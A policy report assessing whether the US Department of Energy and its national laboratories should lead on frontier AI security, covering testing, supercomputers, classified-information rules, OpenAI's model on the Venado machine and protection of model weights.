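# The Department of Energy's national laboratories as the lead institution for frontier AI security

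## What the department does and what leading on frontier AI would involve

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) maintains the country's nuclear weapons, funds much of its research in the physical sciences and owns 17 national laboratories. Since 2023, some laboratory leaders, senators and former officials have argued that the department should also take on some of the government's work on the security risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build almost all of these models. The risks include help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of the models by foreign states, and AI systems that their operators can no longer control.

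People propose the Department of Energy (DOE) to lead on AI security largely because of its history with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Energy Research and Development Administration replaced the commission in 1974, and in 1977 the nuclear weapons work passed to the new DOE. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, recounts this history as a former deputy secretary of the department and adds that most of what DOE does still relates in some way to running the weapons complex or cleaning up after it. The proposals are based on DOE's weapons scientists, supercomputers and long practice at keeping technical secrets, and have little to do with its work on oil or wind power.

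### The department and its laboratories

The weapons work belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE with its own administrator. NNSA maintains a stockpile that Poneman puts at over 3,700 warheads, works to stop other states and groups from getting nuclear weapons, and responds to nuclear emergencies. It oversees three of the 17 laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

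DOE's Office of Science oversees ten more laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*. Argonne, near Chicago, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, come up most often in arguments about AI because each houses one of the department's largest supercomputers. The science laboratories also run large shared instruments that outside researchers can apply to use.

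The remaining four laboratories do mostly energy and environmental work. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, helps private companies develop new nuclear reactors. These companies compete fiercely, so the laboratory signs confidentiality agreements with each and keeps its scientists in separate teams. Poneman thinks DOE could deal with rival AI developers the same way.

Contractors run nearly all of the laboratories. The government owns the site and equipment, while a company, a university or a consortium of both employs the staff and manages the laboratory under a "management and operating" contract. Federal officials supervise the contractor. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when Roosevelt brought in firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide because the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to build the atomic bomb alone. In its *2024 corporate overview*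 (2024), the Department of Energy credits this model with much of the laboratories' lasting vitality, though this is a self-assessment. Poneman counts more than 95,000 contractor staff and some 14,000 federal officials who supervise them, "at least theoretically!", or about seven contractors to each official.

When the Energy Department tests an AI model, the testers are usually a contractor's employees. David Turk, then deputy secretary of energy, told a congressional hearing that the laboratories work for all the other agencies as well as DOE, including on biodefence (Nextgov, *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach to national AI R&D efforts*, 2023).

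Turk meant this as a point in DOE's favour, but it also weakens the case for putting DOE in charge. If any agency can call on the laboratories, another agency could lead and use their expertise. Something similar has already happened with TRAINS, a government taskforce on testing advanced AI models for national security risks. DOE and ten of its laboratories joined, but the chair went to the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Evidence that the laboratories have useful skills therefore only partly settles whether DOE should lead.

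### Five functions

"Leading on frontier AI security" could mean at least five jobs: building models or computing capacity, testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting models and secrets from theft, regulating private developers, and verifying agreements. An institution might be very good at one and a poor choice for another.

Building covers both training models and owning the computers on which to train and run them. It was the main concern of the Department of Energy AI Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in July 2024. The bill would have expanded AI computing across all 17 laboratories and authorised FASST, the AI programme that DOE was then proposing (Defense One, 2024). The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* describe the department's open and classified scientific data as a unique asset for developing frontier models. The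 laboratories can also produce new data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of detailed physical simulations of nuclear reactions and ageing materials, and notes that AI companies are running short of good training data from the internet. Most of this is AI for science, though, and a department could excel at it without protecting anyone from a dangerous model.

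Testing is more central to the security problem. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce dangerous outputs, and someone with the right knowledge then has to judge whether those outputs would help an attacker. For nuclear weapons, much of that knowledge is secret, which gives NNSA an obvious claim to lead this testing. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the Biden White House's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security put NNSA in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. On chemical and biological threats, the department was only to coordinate assessments across the government.

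A more ambitious kind of testing looks for new weapons or methods of attack that an adversary could discover with AI. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the only way to find out what could be discovered is to attempt it at scale. Suppose that half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, look for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break widely used codes. With luck, they have one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. The paper estimates that AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At well under a dollar per attempt, the agents would be better value even if each attempt had only about a millionth of the human team's chance of success.

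These figures are illustrative, not measured. The argument also depends on answers being quick to check. Checking whether a factoring method works takes a moment, but checking a new pathogen or warhead design may take months of physical experiments. For problems that are quick to check, though, I see no easy reply to the argument in the sources. It implies that a serious government tester would need a very large computer of its own, so testing and building overlap here.

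Protecting means keeping a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from foreign intelligence services, and keeping government secrets from leaking through AI systems. DOE and its predecessors have guarded nuclear secrets since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Poneman considers the habit deeply rooted among the contractors. CSIS is more worried because a good deal of AI work at the laboratories happens in less restricted settings than the closed networks that hold classified weapons systems. Every company or cloud service that joins in also gives an intruder another way to reach valuable data.

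A tester can work with a developer's consent for as long as it lasts, but a regulator needs the power to demand information, delay a release and punish a refusal. A September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give DOE such power by requiring developers to submit information about their models for testing and approval, according to Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). DOE could gain a more limited power, over its tenants only, by attaching conditions to the land it is offering companies for data centres. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a think tank, suggested writing security terms into these deals, such as an inventory of each model's architecture, training data and outside components.

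Verifying means checking that another party keeps its promises about AI. Generous and colleagues recommend exploring treaties on military AI and norms on attacking AI infrastructure, and such agreements would need inspectors or instruments. NNSA's work against the spread of nuclear weapons is the government's closest model for this. There is little to verify for now. President Trump said on 29 September 2026 that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

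### The case for the department and the case against

Poneman makes the fullest case for DOE. He calls it the executive agency with the deepest technical competence, and cites its secrecy practices, three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its experience of working with competing companies at once. He adds that DOE has expertise and authority on electricity, which he thinks may be the worst bottleneck for AI. Jill Hruby, who headed NNSA in 2024, stressed that no other federal agency could match DOE's combination of science and national security. Manchin said the laboratories were ready for the job. Hawley and Blumenthal worry instead that the risks of AI are growing without any check on the companies, and the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) presents a DOE evaluation programme as the remedy.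 Apart from the senators, these advocates all work or used to work for DOE, so they know it well but also have reasons to want it to grow.

Some of the strongest doubts come from the same circle. While promoting a multi-billion-dollar DOE programme in 2023, Rick Stevens, who leads computing research at Argonne, told an advisory committee that only DOE and NNSA could do this research responsibly. Yet he also said, according to Taylor (2023), in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*, that DOE was "probably not the right organization" to take charge of monitoring and regulating AI. Poneman concedes that the comparison with the Manhattan Project soon breaks down, since the money, talent and intellectual property in AI are in private hands, and he wants the White House to direct policy with DOE as a partner to other departments. Generous and colleagues report that the national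 security agencies can hardly use the most powerful models for many important defence needs, mostly because they lack computers and cannot procure quickly. They find the structural and cultural barriers inside the laboratories so stubborn that they would create a separate, shielded organisation for the new work. Fink (2024), in *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, records concern in Congress about whether NNSA can finish its existing construction projects on time and within budget, and whether it can hire and keep enough staff. An AI mission would compete for some of the same people.

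These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because most of the favourable evidence concerns building, testing and protecting, while Stevens objects to regulating. The disagreement is over whether one institution should do all of these jobs, and how far the laboratories' record with nuclear weapons is evidence that they are suited to a technology that private firms control.

### Who holds the functions in 2026

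No single agency holds all five. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up classified testing of models' cyber capabilities. DOE also has a share of the testing. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page (2024) lists adversarial testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for cyber threats to the power grid. DOE also leads the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme that began in November 2025. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the programme, but its director, Darío Gil, complained that it has too little money in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

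Nobody in the government regulates frontier models as such. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported little sign that Congress would pass the first federal law to oversee them, despite a rush of proposals. Representative Ro Khanna called for a new agency modeled on those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill that would have developers test their models with government experts.

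In the meantime, the companies largely oversee themselves. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six of them agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Justice Department has its own task force to prosecute misuse of AI and protect American AI technology, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

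The job of coordinating all this went to a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) names its four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them comes from DOE. The force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, or until about the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

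## The laboratories' supercomputers compared with private AI clusters

In 2024, Poneman counted three of the world's fastest supercomputers among DOE's advantages. DOE still had three machines near the top of the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest scientific computers, in November 2026, when they ranked second, third and fourth, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). However, the list ranks machines by their speed at a kind of arithmetic that suits physics simulations. AI developers train their models with a different kind, and private companies own far more of the hardware for it than the laboratories do.

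### The machines

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, held first place on the TOP500 list until June 2026, when a Chinese system called LineShine overtook it. El Capitan is used to check that US nuclear weapons are safe and reliable, and it also runs simulations for Los Alamos and Sandia, according to SlashGear's *The Top Supercomputer In The World Is Also The Largest*. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, is third and Aurora, at Argonne, is fourth. In 2022 Frontier became the first computer to reach an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ calculations a second, in the arithmetic that the TOP500 uses. All three get most of their speed from accelerators, chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which AI companies also use to train their models.

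Since October 2025, DOE has promoted a second group of machines, meant wholly or partly for AI. Only Lux, at Oak Ridge, seems to have opened to scientists by late 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) described it in November as the first live supercomputer of the Genesis Mission and calculated from its published speed that it has about 4,030 GPUs.

Argonne's plans are much larger and have gone less smoothly. In October 2025 DOE announced two machines there with the chip maker NVIDIA and the cloud company Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice would have 100,000. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* said that construction of Equinox would begin immediately, and Marshall's (2025) *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* gave its delivery date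 as the first half of 2026. But at the end of June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still listed both machines as "in the planning stages". Oracle had agreed to give DOE's researchers access to its own AI computers in the meantime.

In July Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build and use a centre with 100,000 GPUs on its site. NVIDIA had agreed to supply the chips, but *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory still needed at least one partner to assemble the system or provide the infrastructure. The site and size match Solstice, so this may be the same project under a new name.

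Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Berkeley are waiting for other systems (NNSA, 2026; Verdict; NVIDIA, 2026). DOE also plans to connect its supercomputers, experimental facilities and data through a single Genesis Mission platform (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025).

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Main suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | AMD MI300A | HPE, AMD | Running |
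| Frontier | Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X | HPE, AMD | Running |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel Data Center GPU Max | HPE, Intel | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | HPE, AMD | Open to users in November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | NVIDIA, Oracle | In planning at the end of June 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | NVIDIA, Oracle | In planning at the end of June 2026 |
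| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | HPE, NVIDIA | Full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | HPE, AMD | Delivery expected in 2028, first users in 2029 |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Dell, NVIDIA | Still to come in June 2026 |

### Why the rankings are a poor guide to AI

A computer that stores each number in 64 binary digits, or bits, can keep about 16 significant decimal digits. A simulation of an explosion needs that much precision because it calculates each moment from the one before, and a small rounding error can grow over millions of steps. The TOP500 therefore uses a test called High Performance Linpack, which measures how fast a machine solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic.

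Training an AI model requires much less numerical precision. The software repeatedly adjusts billions of weights by tiny amounts, using random samples of data that are noisy anyway. Rounding errors mostly disappear in this noise, so developers can do most of the work with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. These shorter numbers take up less memory and move faster, and chip makers can fit many more of the circuits that multiply them onto each chip.

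Lux's theoretical peak speed is 63 times as high in 8-bit arithmetic, the kind that matters for training, as in 64-bit arithmetic. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux, lists the peaks as 20 exaflops at 8 bits and 317 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) at 64 bits. The ratio is even higher for NVIDIA's coming Vera Rubin chips. NVIDIA claims that a single large rack will reach 5 petaflops at 64 bits and more than 7 exaflops for AI.

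As a result, a machine's place on the list can be misleading. Lux ranked only 14th in November, with about a sixth of Frontier's score. LineShine, which has no accelerators, drops from first place to fourth on a second benchmark that allows lower precision for much of the calculation, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026). *Оновлений TOP500*, a Ukrainian-language article in Компьютерное Обозрение, reported in late 2025 that Aurora reaches 11.6 exaflops on this second benchmark but only about one on the standard test.

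Suppliers' figures can overstate the laboratories' computing power. NVIDIA advertised up to 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for Solstice and Equinox together, about 800 times El Capitan's theoretical peak of 2.7 exaflops. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* points out that the two figures measure calculations at different levels of precision, since NVIDIA almost certainly counted 8-bit or 4-bit calculations. Solstice should still be much faster than El Capitan for AI, but by far less than 800 times.

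### How long a training run would take

To estimate whether DOE could train a frontier model on its existing machines, suppose that the training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, an illustrative size for a frontier model. Suppose also that the chips average 35% of their peak speed, because they spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other.

El Capitan has roughly 44,500 accelerators, and each can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. These are round figures, but they are good enough for an estimate:

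- Peak speed: 44,500 × 10¹⁵ = 4.45 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second.
- Realistic speed: 4.45 × 10¹⁹ × 0.35 ≈ 1.56 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second.
- Time needed: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.56 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little over a year.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic might halve the training time. The estimate for Lux is firmer because Oak Ridge publishes the machine's 8-bit speed. At 35% of 20 exaflops, Lux would need about two years and three months. Aurora would take about 16 months, even if it could train a model as fast as it runs the lower-precision benchmark.

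So DOE could probably train a model of this size, but only by dedicating one of its best machines to the job for a year or more. If that machine were El Capitan, the weapons laboratories would lose their main simulation tool for that time. The estimate also excludes failed attempts and the many smaller experiments developers run before committing to a full-sized model.

If Solstice's chips are about as fast as those in Lux, its 100,000 GPUs could finish the same run in about 33 days. The case for DOE as a builder of frontier models therefore depends mostly on Solstice, which DOE does not yet have.

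### The private clusters

The research group Epoch AI measures AI data centres by the number of NVIDIA H100 chips, introduced in 2022, that would do the same work. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Epoch put the combined total for the two biggest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at about 2.12 million H100s. An H100 is about as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as one of El Capitan's accelerators, so El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,500 H100s, or 2% of that total. Solstice would be equivalent to about 12%, if each of its Blackwell chips matches two and a half H100s.

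The companies also use far more electricity. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2 had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts. By Tom's Hardware's figures, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together use 93 megawatts. This comparison is cruder, since a site's capacity covers more than its computers. But it probably understates the gap in AI computing, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

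DOE also has to buy its chips in a market that these companies dominate. The TOP500's organisers say that five large American cloud companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Only 27 new machines joined the TOP500 list in November 2026, the fewest since it began in 1993, and ITPro attributes this to AI companies buying up memory and other components. A government that wanted to match the private clusters would have to outbid the companies or take chips from them.

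### How the department buys its machines

DOE's usual way of buying a supercomputer is slow. The laboratory chooses a supplier years in advance and often orders chips that are not yet on sale, while its scientists adapt their software to the new design. Oak Ridge is buying Discovery by this older method, according to Electronics360. DOE announced the machine in October 2025, and it will probably not open to users until 2029. AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

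The laboratories' slow way of buying supercomputers has worked. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan are all running, and DOE's Exascale Computing Project prepared scientific software for them while the laboratories were buying the hardware. In 2012, well before the AI boom, Oak Ridge built Titan, the first supercomputer to use GPUs at scale. This is good evidence that the laboratories can specify and run very large computers, which matters for whether DOE could build a large computing centre for AI security.

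DOE tried a faster approach with Lux. AMD, which makes the chips, is investing in the machine alongside the department, and scientists could use it about 13 months after the announcement. Lux and Discovery together are a $1 billion deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The University of Chicago's *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* describes sharing investment and computing power as the department's new model, and credits it with bringing supercomputers online faster.

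In return, DOE gives up some control. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, and each node has eight GPUs. Half of the time goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users, including AMD, which will develop and test its own products on the machine and help bring in other customers. Paying users' projects can last up to five years. If the government wanted all of Lux for a month to test a dangerous new model, officials might have to negotiate with those users first.

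Argonne would rely even more heavily on private money. It wants at least $6 billion from investors in the first 18 months of its new centre and hopes to use little taxpayer funding, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Companies could pay to reserve part of the capacity. In July the laboratory was still asking for ideas on how to govern the centre and allocate computing time, so it is not yet clear whether a government tester would get priority. The suppliers also have their own interests, since NVIDIA, AMD and Oracle all do business with the AI developers whose models DOE would be testing.

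### Which security work needs this hardware

Only training a frontier model requires a computer on the scale of Solstice or larger. Testing one usually takes far less computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per model weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, while running the finished model takes about two per weight for each token it reads or writes.

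Suppose a developer used 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train a model on 30 trillion tokens, and testers then ran a billion tokens through it, equivalent to thousands of long conversations. The tests would need about one ninety-thousandth of the computation used in training. Lux could do this in about 46 minutes, even at a tenth of its peak 8-bit speed. Lux also has enough memory, since the eight GPUs in each node hold 2.3 terabytes and a model with a few trillion 8-bit weights would fit on two or three of its more than 500 nodes.

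The large-scale search for new methods of attack that Generous and colleagues propose would take much more computing. Lux would need about a month if the AI agents used a trillion tokens. A tester who wanted to run several such searches at once would have good reason to ask for a larger machine, but not one that could train a frontier model from scratch.

For testing AI models on nuclear weapons knowledge, the computer's location matters more than its size. The questions and answers may themselves be secret, so the model has to run on a classified system. Lux is unsuitable because its security controls, which DOE rates "Moderate," allow export-controlled data but are not meant for classified work. DOE therefore can't use its newest AI machine for the testing it has the strongest claim to lead. El Capitan handles weapons work, but AI testing there would displace simulations. A better arrangement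 would be a modest cluster of recent GPUs inside a classified facility and a developer willing to install its model there, as has already happened at Los Alamos.

Even with enough computers, testers may run short of people to judge the results. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at Oak Ridge, told MeriTalk that AI can generate so much that "we're starting to become the bottleneck in verifying it". He was talking about scientific ideas, but red-teaming also depends on expert judgement. Oak Ridge runs the world's third-fastest supercomputer, but his team had been using a private company's AI system, Google's AlphaEvolve, to speed up scientific software on Frontier, and cut some tasks from months or possibly years to days.

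The supercomputers would do little to help DOE regulate developers, and protecting a company's model from theft depends on good security at the company. The laboratories' engineers, more than their machines, might help inspectors judge whether another country's account of its AI computing is plausible, because they have experience with large clusters.

DOE's computers are a reasonable argument for giving it a large part in testing, but other agencies can also use them and draw on the laboratories' staff. Oak Ridge already sells time on Lux to public and private customers, with a minimum purchase of 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough for CAISI to run a great many tests.

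## How the laboratories handle classified information, and whether it suits AI models

The Atomic Energy Act gives DOE authority over nuclear weapons secrets across the whole government, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). CAISI can rent computing time from Oak Ridge, but it can handle these secrets only under DOE's rules. DOE is therefore hard to replace as a judge of what nuclear weapons information AI models contain. Its authority is weaker evidence that it could protect AI companies' own secrets, because companies run their models for millions of customers, while only a small number of people with clearances ever see a warhead design.

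### Restricted Data

Most nuclear weapons secrets are legally called Restricted Data. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data the government has declassified or moved to another category.

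Under Executive Order 13526, which covers military, diplomatic and intelligence secrets, information becomes classified only when an official decides that it needs protection and marks it. Restricted Data needs no such decision. If a laboratory scientist works out a new way to make a warhead smaller, DOE presumes that the idea is secret until its Director of Classification rules on it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces this practice to the Manhattan Project, where all atomic-energy information was "born classified". Officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until they considered releasing some of that information, around the end of the war.

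The director first checks that nobody wants the information kept secret for a forbidden reason, such as hiding a mistake or restraining competition. The regulation sets a presumption for many subjects. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, while mathematics, biology and general descriptions of how to produce nuclear material are presumed open. The director then considers whether the particular information would help a terrorist or another state build a weapon, and whether it is already so well known that classifying it would make the whole system look foolish. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director can't classify the information.

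Only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private party produced without a government contract. They must make the decision themselves, in writing, and publish a notice of it. DOE therefore doesn't automatically control whatever a private company discovers, though the term "born classified" suggests it does. This procedure might work for a lone inventor with an alarming idea, but it would work badly for an AI model that could give thousands of people such an idea in a day.

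The same regulation treats anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals classified information" as classified matter. If a commercial model could reliably produce a correct warhead design, DOE could argue that the model's weights fit this description, even if the company had trained it entirely on public text. It is much less clear whether a court would enforce that claim.

### Who may see it

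A Top Secret clearance is enough for most government secrets, but it doesn't by itself give access to Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) requires a separate authorisation called Q, or a lower one called L for Restricted Data at the Confidential level, the least sensitive of the three classification levels. Applicants go through a background investigation and sign a nondisclosure agreement. They must also show that their work requires the particular information, whatever their rank and even if they hold a Q clearance. The work has to be done in approved rooms and on approved computer networks, and those networks usually have no internet connection.

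Only US citizens can hold these clearances. DOE can give a foreign national limited access in rare cases, if the person has unusual skills that a mission urgently needs and no qualified citizen is available. AI companies hire researchers from all over the world, so this rule alone would exclude many of the people who know a given model best.

Not all 17 laboratories keep classified information. Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* describes the lab as an unclassified facility, although a few of its staff hold clearances for their work. Advocates who cite the laboratories' long experience with nuclear secrets mean mainly the three weapons laboratories.

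### Judging a model's answers

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a model to design a warhead and gets several pages of confident-sounding physics. She can check the general principles against published books, but she can't tell whether the critical dimensions are right. A weapons designer at Los Alamos might know at a glance and still be unable to tell her. DOE's regulation forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, because a comment could show an adversary which of many published claims to believe. A model's answer isn't quite open literature, but commenting on its accuracy could help an adversary in the same way.

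Even very short verdicts can reveal secrets. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 possible values for a secret dimension, and the engineer may ask an expert which half of the list contains the correct value. Each reply halves the possibilities, so ten replies are enough to find the value, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Test scores reveal less, but a company that submitted many slightly different versions of a model and received an exact score for each would gradually learn something about the right answers.

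The testers therefore have to give the company a coarse result, and the company has to fix the problem without a full explanation. The easiest fix is to make the model refuse the whole subject, which would probably also block harmless questions about reactor physics or arms control. Companies can partly solve this by employing people with Q clearances, but those employees can't explain the classified details to uncleared colleagues who train the model.

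Another agency could still run the tests, because DOE has a procedure for giving other agencies' employees access to Restricted Data when their official work requires it. CAISI could have its own small cleared team. DOE's advantage also doesn't extend much beyond nuclear weapons. Information about pathogens, poisons or cyberattacks isn't Restricted Data, and when the government classifies it, it does so under the executive order, which many agencies use.

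### OpenAI's model on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory has already put a private company's model on a classified computer. In January 2025 it agreed with OpenAI to install one of the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer. The plan from the start was to move Venado to a classified network and share it among the three weapons laboratories.

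That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Sources differ slightly on when Venado moved to the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in late August that the move had happened "earlier this year", while Vox dates it to August and reports that scientists had used the model for a wide range of research before then. If Vox is right, Venado was not yet on the classified network in May, so the guards were protecting OpenAI's trade secrets more than the government's nuclear secrets.

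Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, about 6% as many accelerators as El Capitan. That is enough to run o3 for the staff of three laboratories, who type questions at their desks much as the public does with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

The laboratory listed the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats among its intended uses. Most of the work Vox describes is weapons science, such as simulating how a defective warhead would behave. Venado is therefore good evidence that a weapons laboratory can host a company's model on a classified machine and that a company will agree to it. It is much weaker evidence about testing models, because the laboratory installed o3 mainly as a research tool.

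OpenAI usually improves its models by studying how people use them, but it seems to learn little from their use on Venado. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised that researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used the model on nuclear security and advise on safety. These researchers could learn a good deal about how the model performs, but they would have to keep much of it to themselves. The laboratory's announcement mentions no way for questions or answers to return to the company.

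OpenAI also loses some control on Venado, because the government has a copy of the weights on its own machine. When OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified network, it instead kept the model in a cloud service, where it could keep running its own safety filters with cleared employees involved, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026). The company argued that this made its limits on use, including a ban on directing autonomous weapons, easier to enforce.

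For testing dangerous capabilities, the Venado arrangement is better for the government, because testers often want to see what a model can do with its filters off and don't want the developer to read secret questions. The cloud arrangement lets a developer easily update the model and its filters, and perhaps withdraw the service in a dispute. On a closed machine, someone has to bring in each new version, so a government tester would need an agreement for regular deliveries, preferably before each public release, or would soon be testing an old model.

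### Whether nuclear secrecy suits model weights

A stolen warhead design is of limited use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are expensive to make and which governments can guard and count. A thief who steals an AI model's weights, however, has most of what is needed to run it. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief could then run it on a single modern server with eight good GPUs. Using the weights also doesn't require understanding them, whereas a bomb design has to go to people who can build from it.

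Nuclear work was also easier to keep secret in its early days than AI is now. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the AI office at Los Alamos, told Vox that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy then, whereas everyone can now follow AI and much of the work is open source. Companies can't run a commercial model on an isolated network, because they have to load it onto many servers, often in several data centres, and let the public send it questions over the internet. A rival can also collect a model's answers and train its own model to imitate them without obtaining the weights.

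The laboratories' methods fit best before a company releases a model, when the model has no customers and the company could keep the weights on a closed cluster that few people can enter. Background checks, need-to-know rules and advice on foreign intelligence services would help at that stage. After release, security depends more on the design of the computers. For example, a company can limit how fast data leaves its servers, so that text answers get out but copying a terabyte of weights would take impractically long. Such limits are ordinary computer security, and DOE's decades of guarding nuclear secrets don't make it the obvious agency to lead that work.

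Securing a model at a laboratory does almost nothing to protect copies elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that spies have a 10% chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and a 1% chance of stealing the copy at Los Alamos. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9%. Perfect security at Los Alamos would reduce this only to 10%, while halving the developer's risk would reduce it to about 6%.

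Classification law also does little to protect the weights a company holds. The executive order on classified information applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a company's weights. Restricted Data can include private information, but only about nuclear matters. So DOE could require a laboratory to protect its copy of o3 as strictly as nuclear secrets, but it would have no comparable power over the same file in OpenAI's data centres.

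Secrets can also leak out of a model that a laboratory trains on classified data. Vox reports that information from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests now serves as training data for AI. Training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights, so nobody can black out a secret as they would in a document. A chatbot trained on several weapons programmes might reveal details of the others to a scientist who has a Q clearance but a need to know about only one. It is safer to keep the secrets in separate files and give the model access to only the files that the user is allowed to see. Los Alamos still keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes and off any accessible network.

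### Partnerships as a way in for spies

In a CSIS analysis, research intern Jacob Wentz raises concerns about the wider connections between laboratories and AI companies. He argues that foreign spies will avoid the well-defended weapons networks and attack a partner with weaker security. His main example of a future target is a proposed cloud platform for sharing scientific data among laboratories, universities and companies. The Chinese-linked group Silk Typhoon has already used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data from other targets.

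Wentz also fears that a theft could escalate. Spies who only wanted a company's training data might break into a system close to nuclear weapons work, and officials might mistake the break-in for reconnaissance of the weapons. The United States could then retaliate much more strongly than it would for commercial espionage. He adds that this prospect might deter some attackers.

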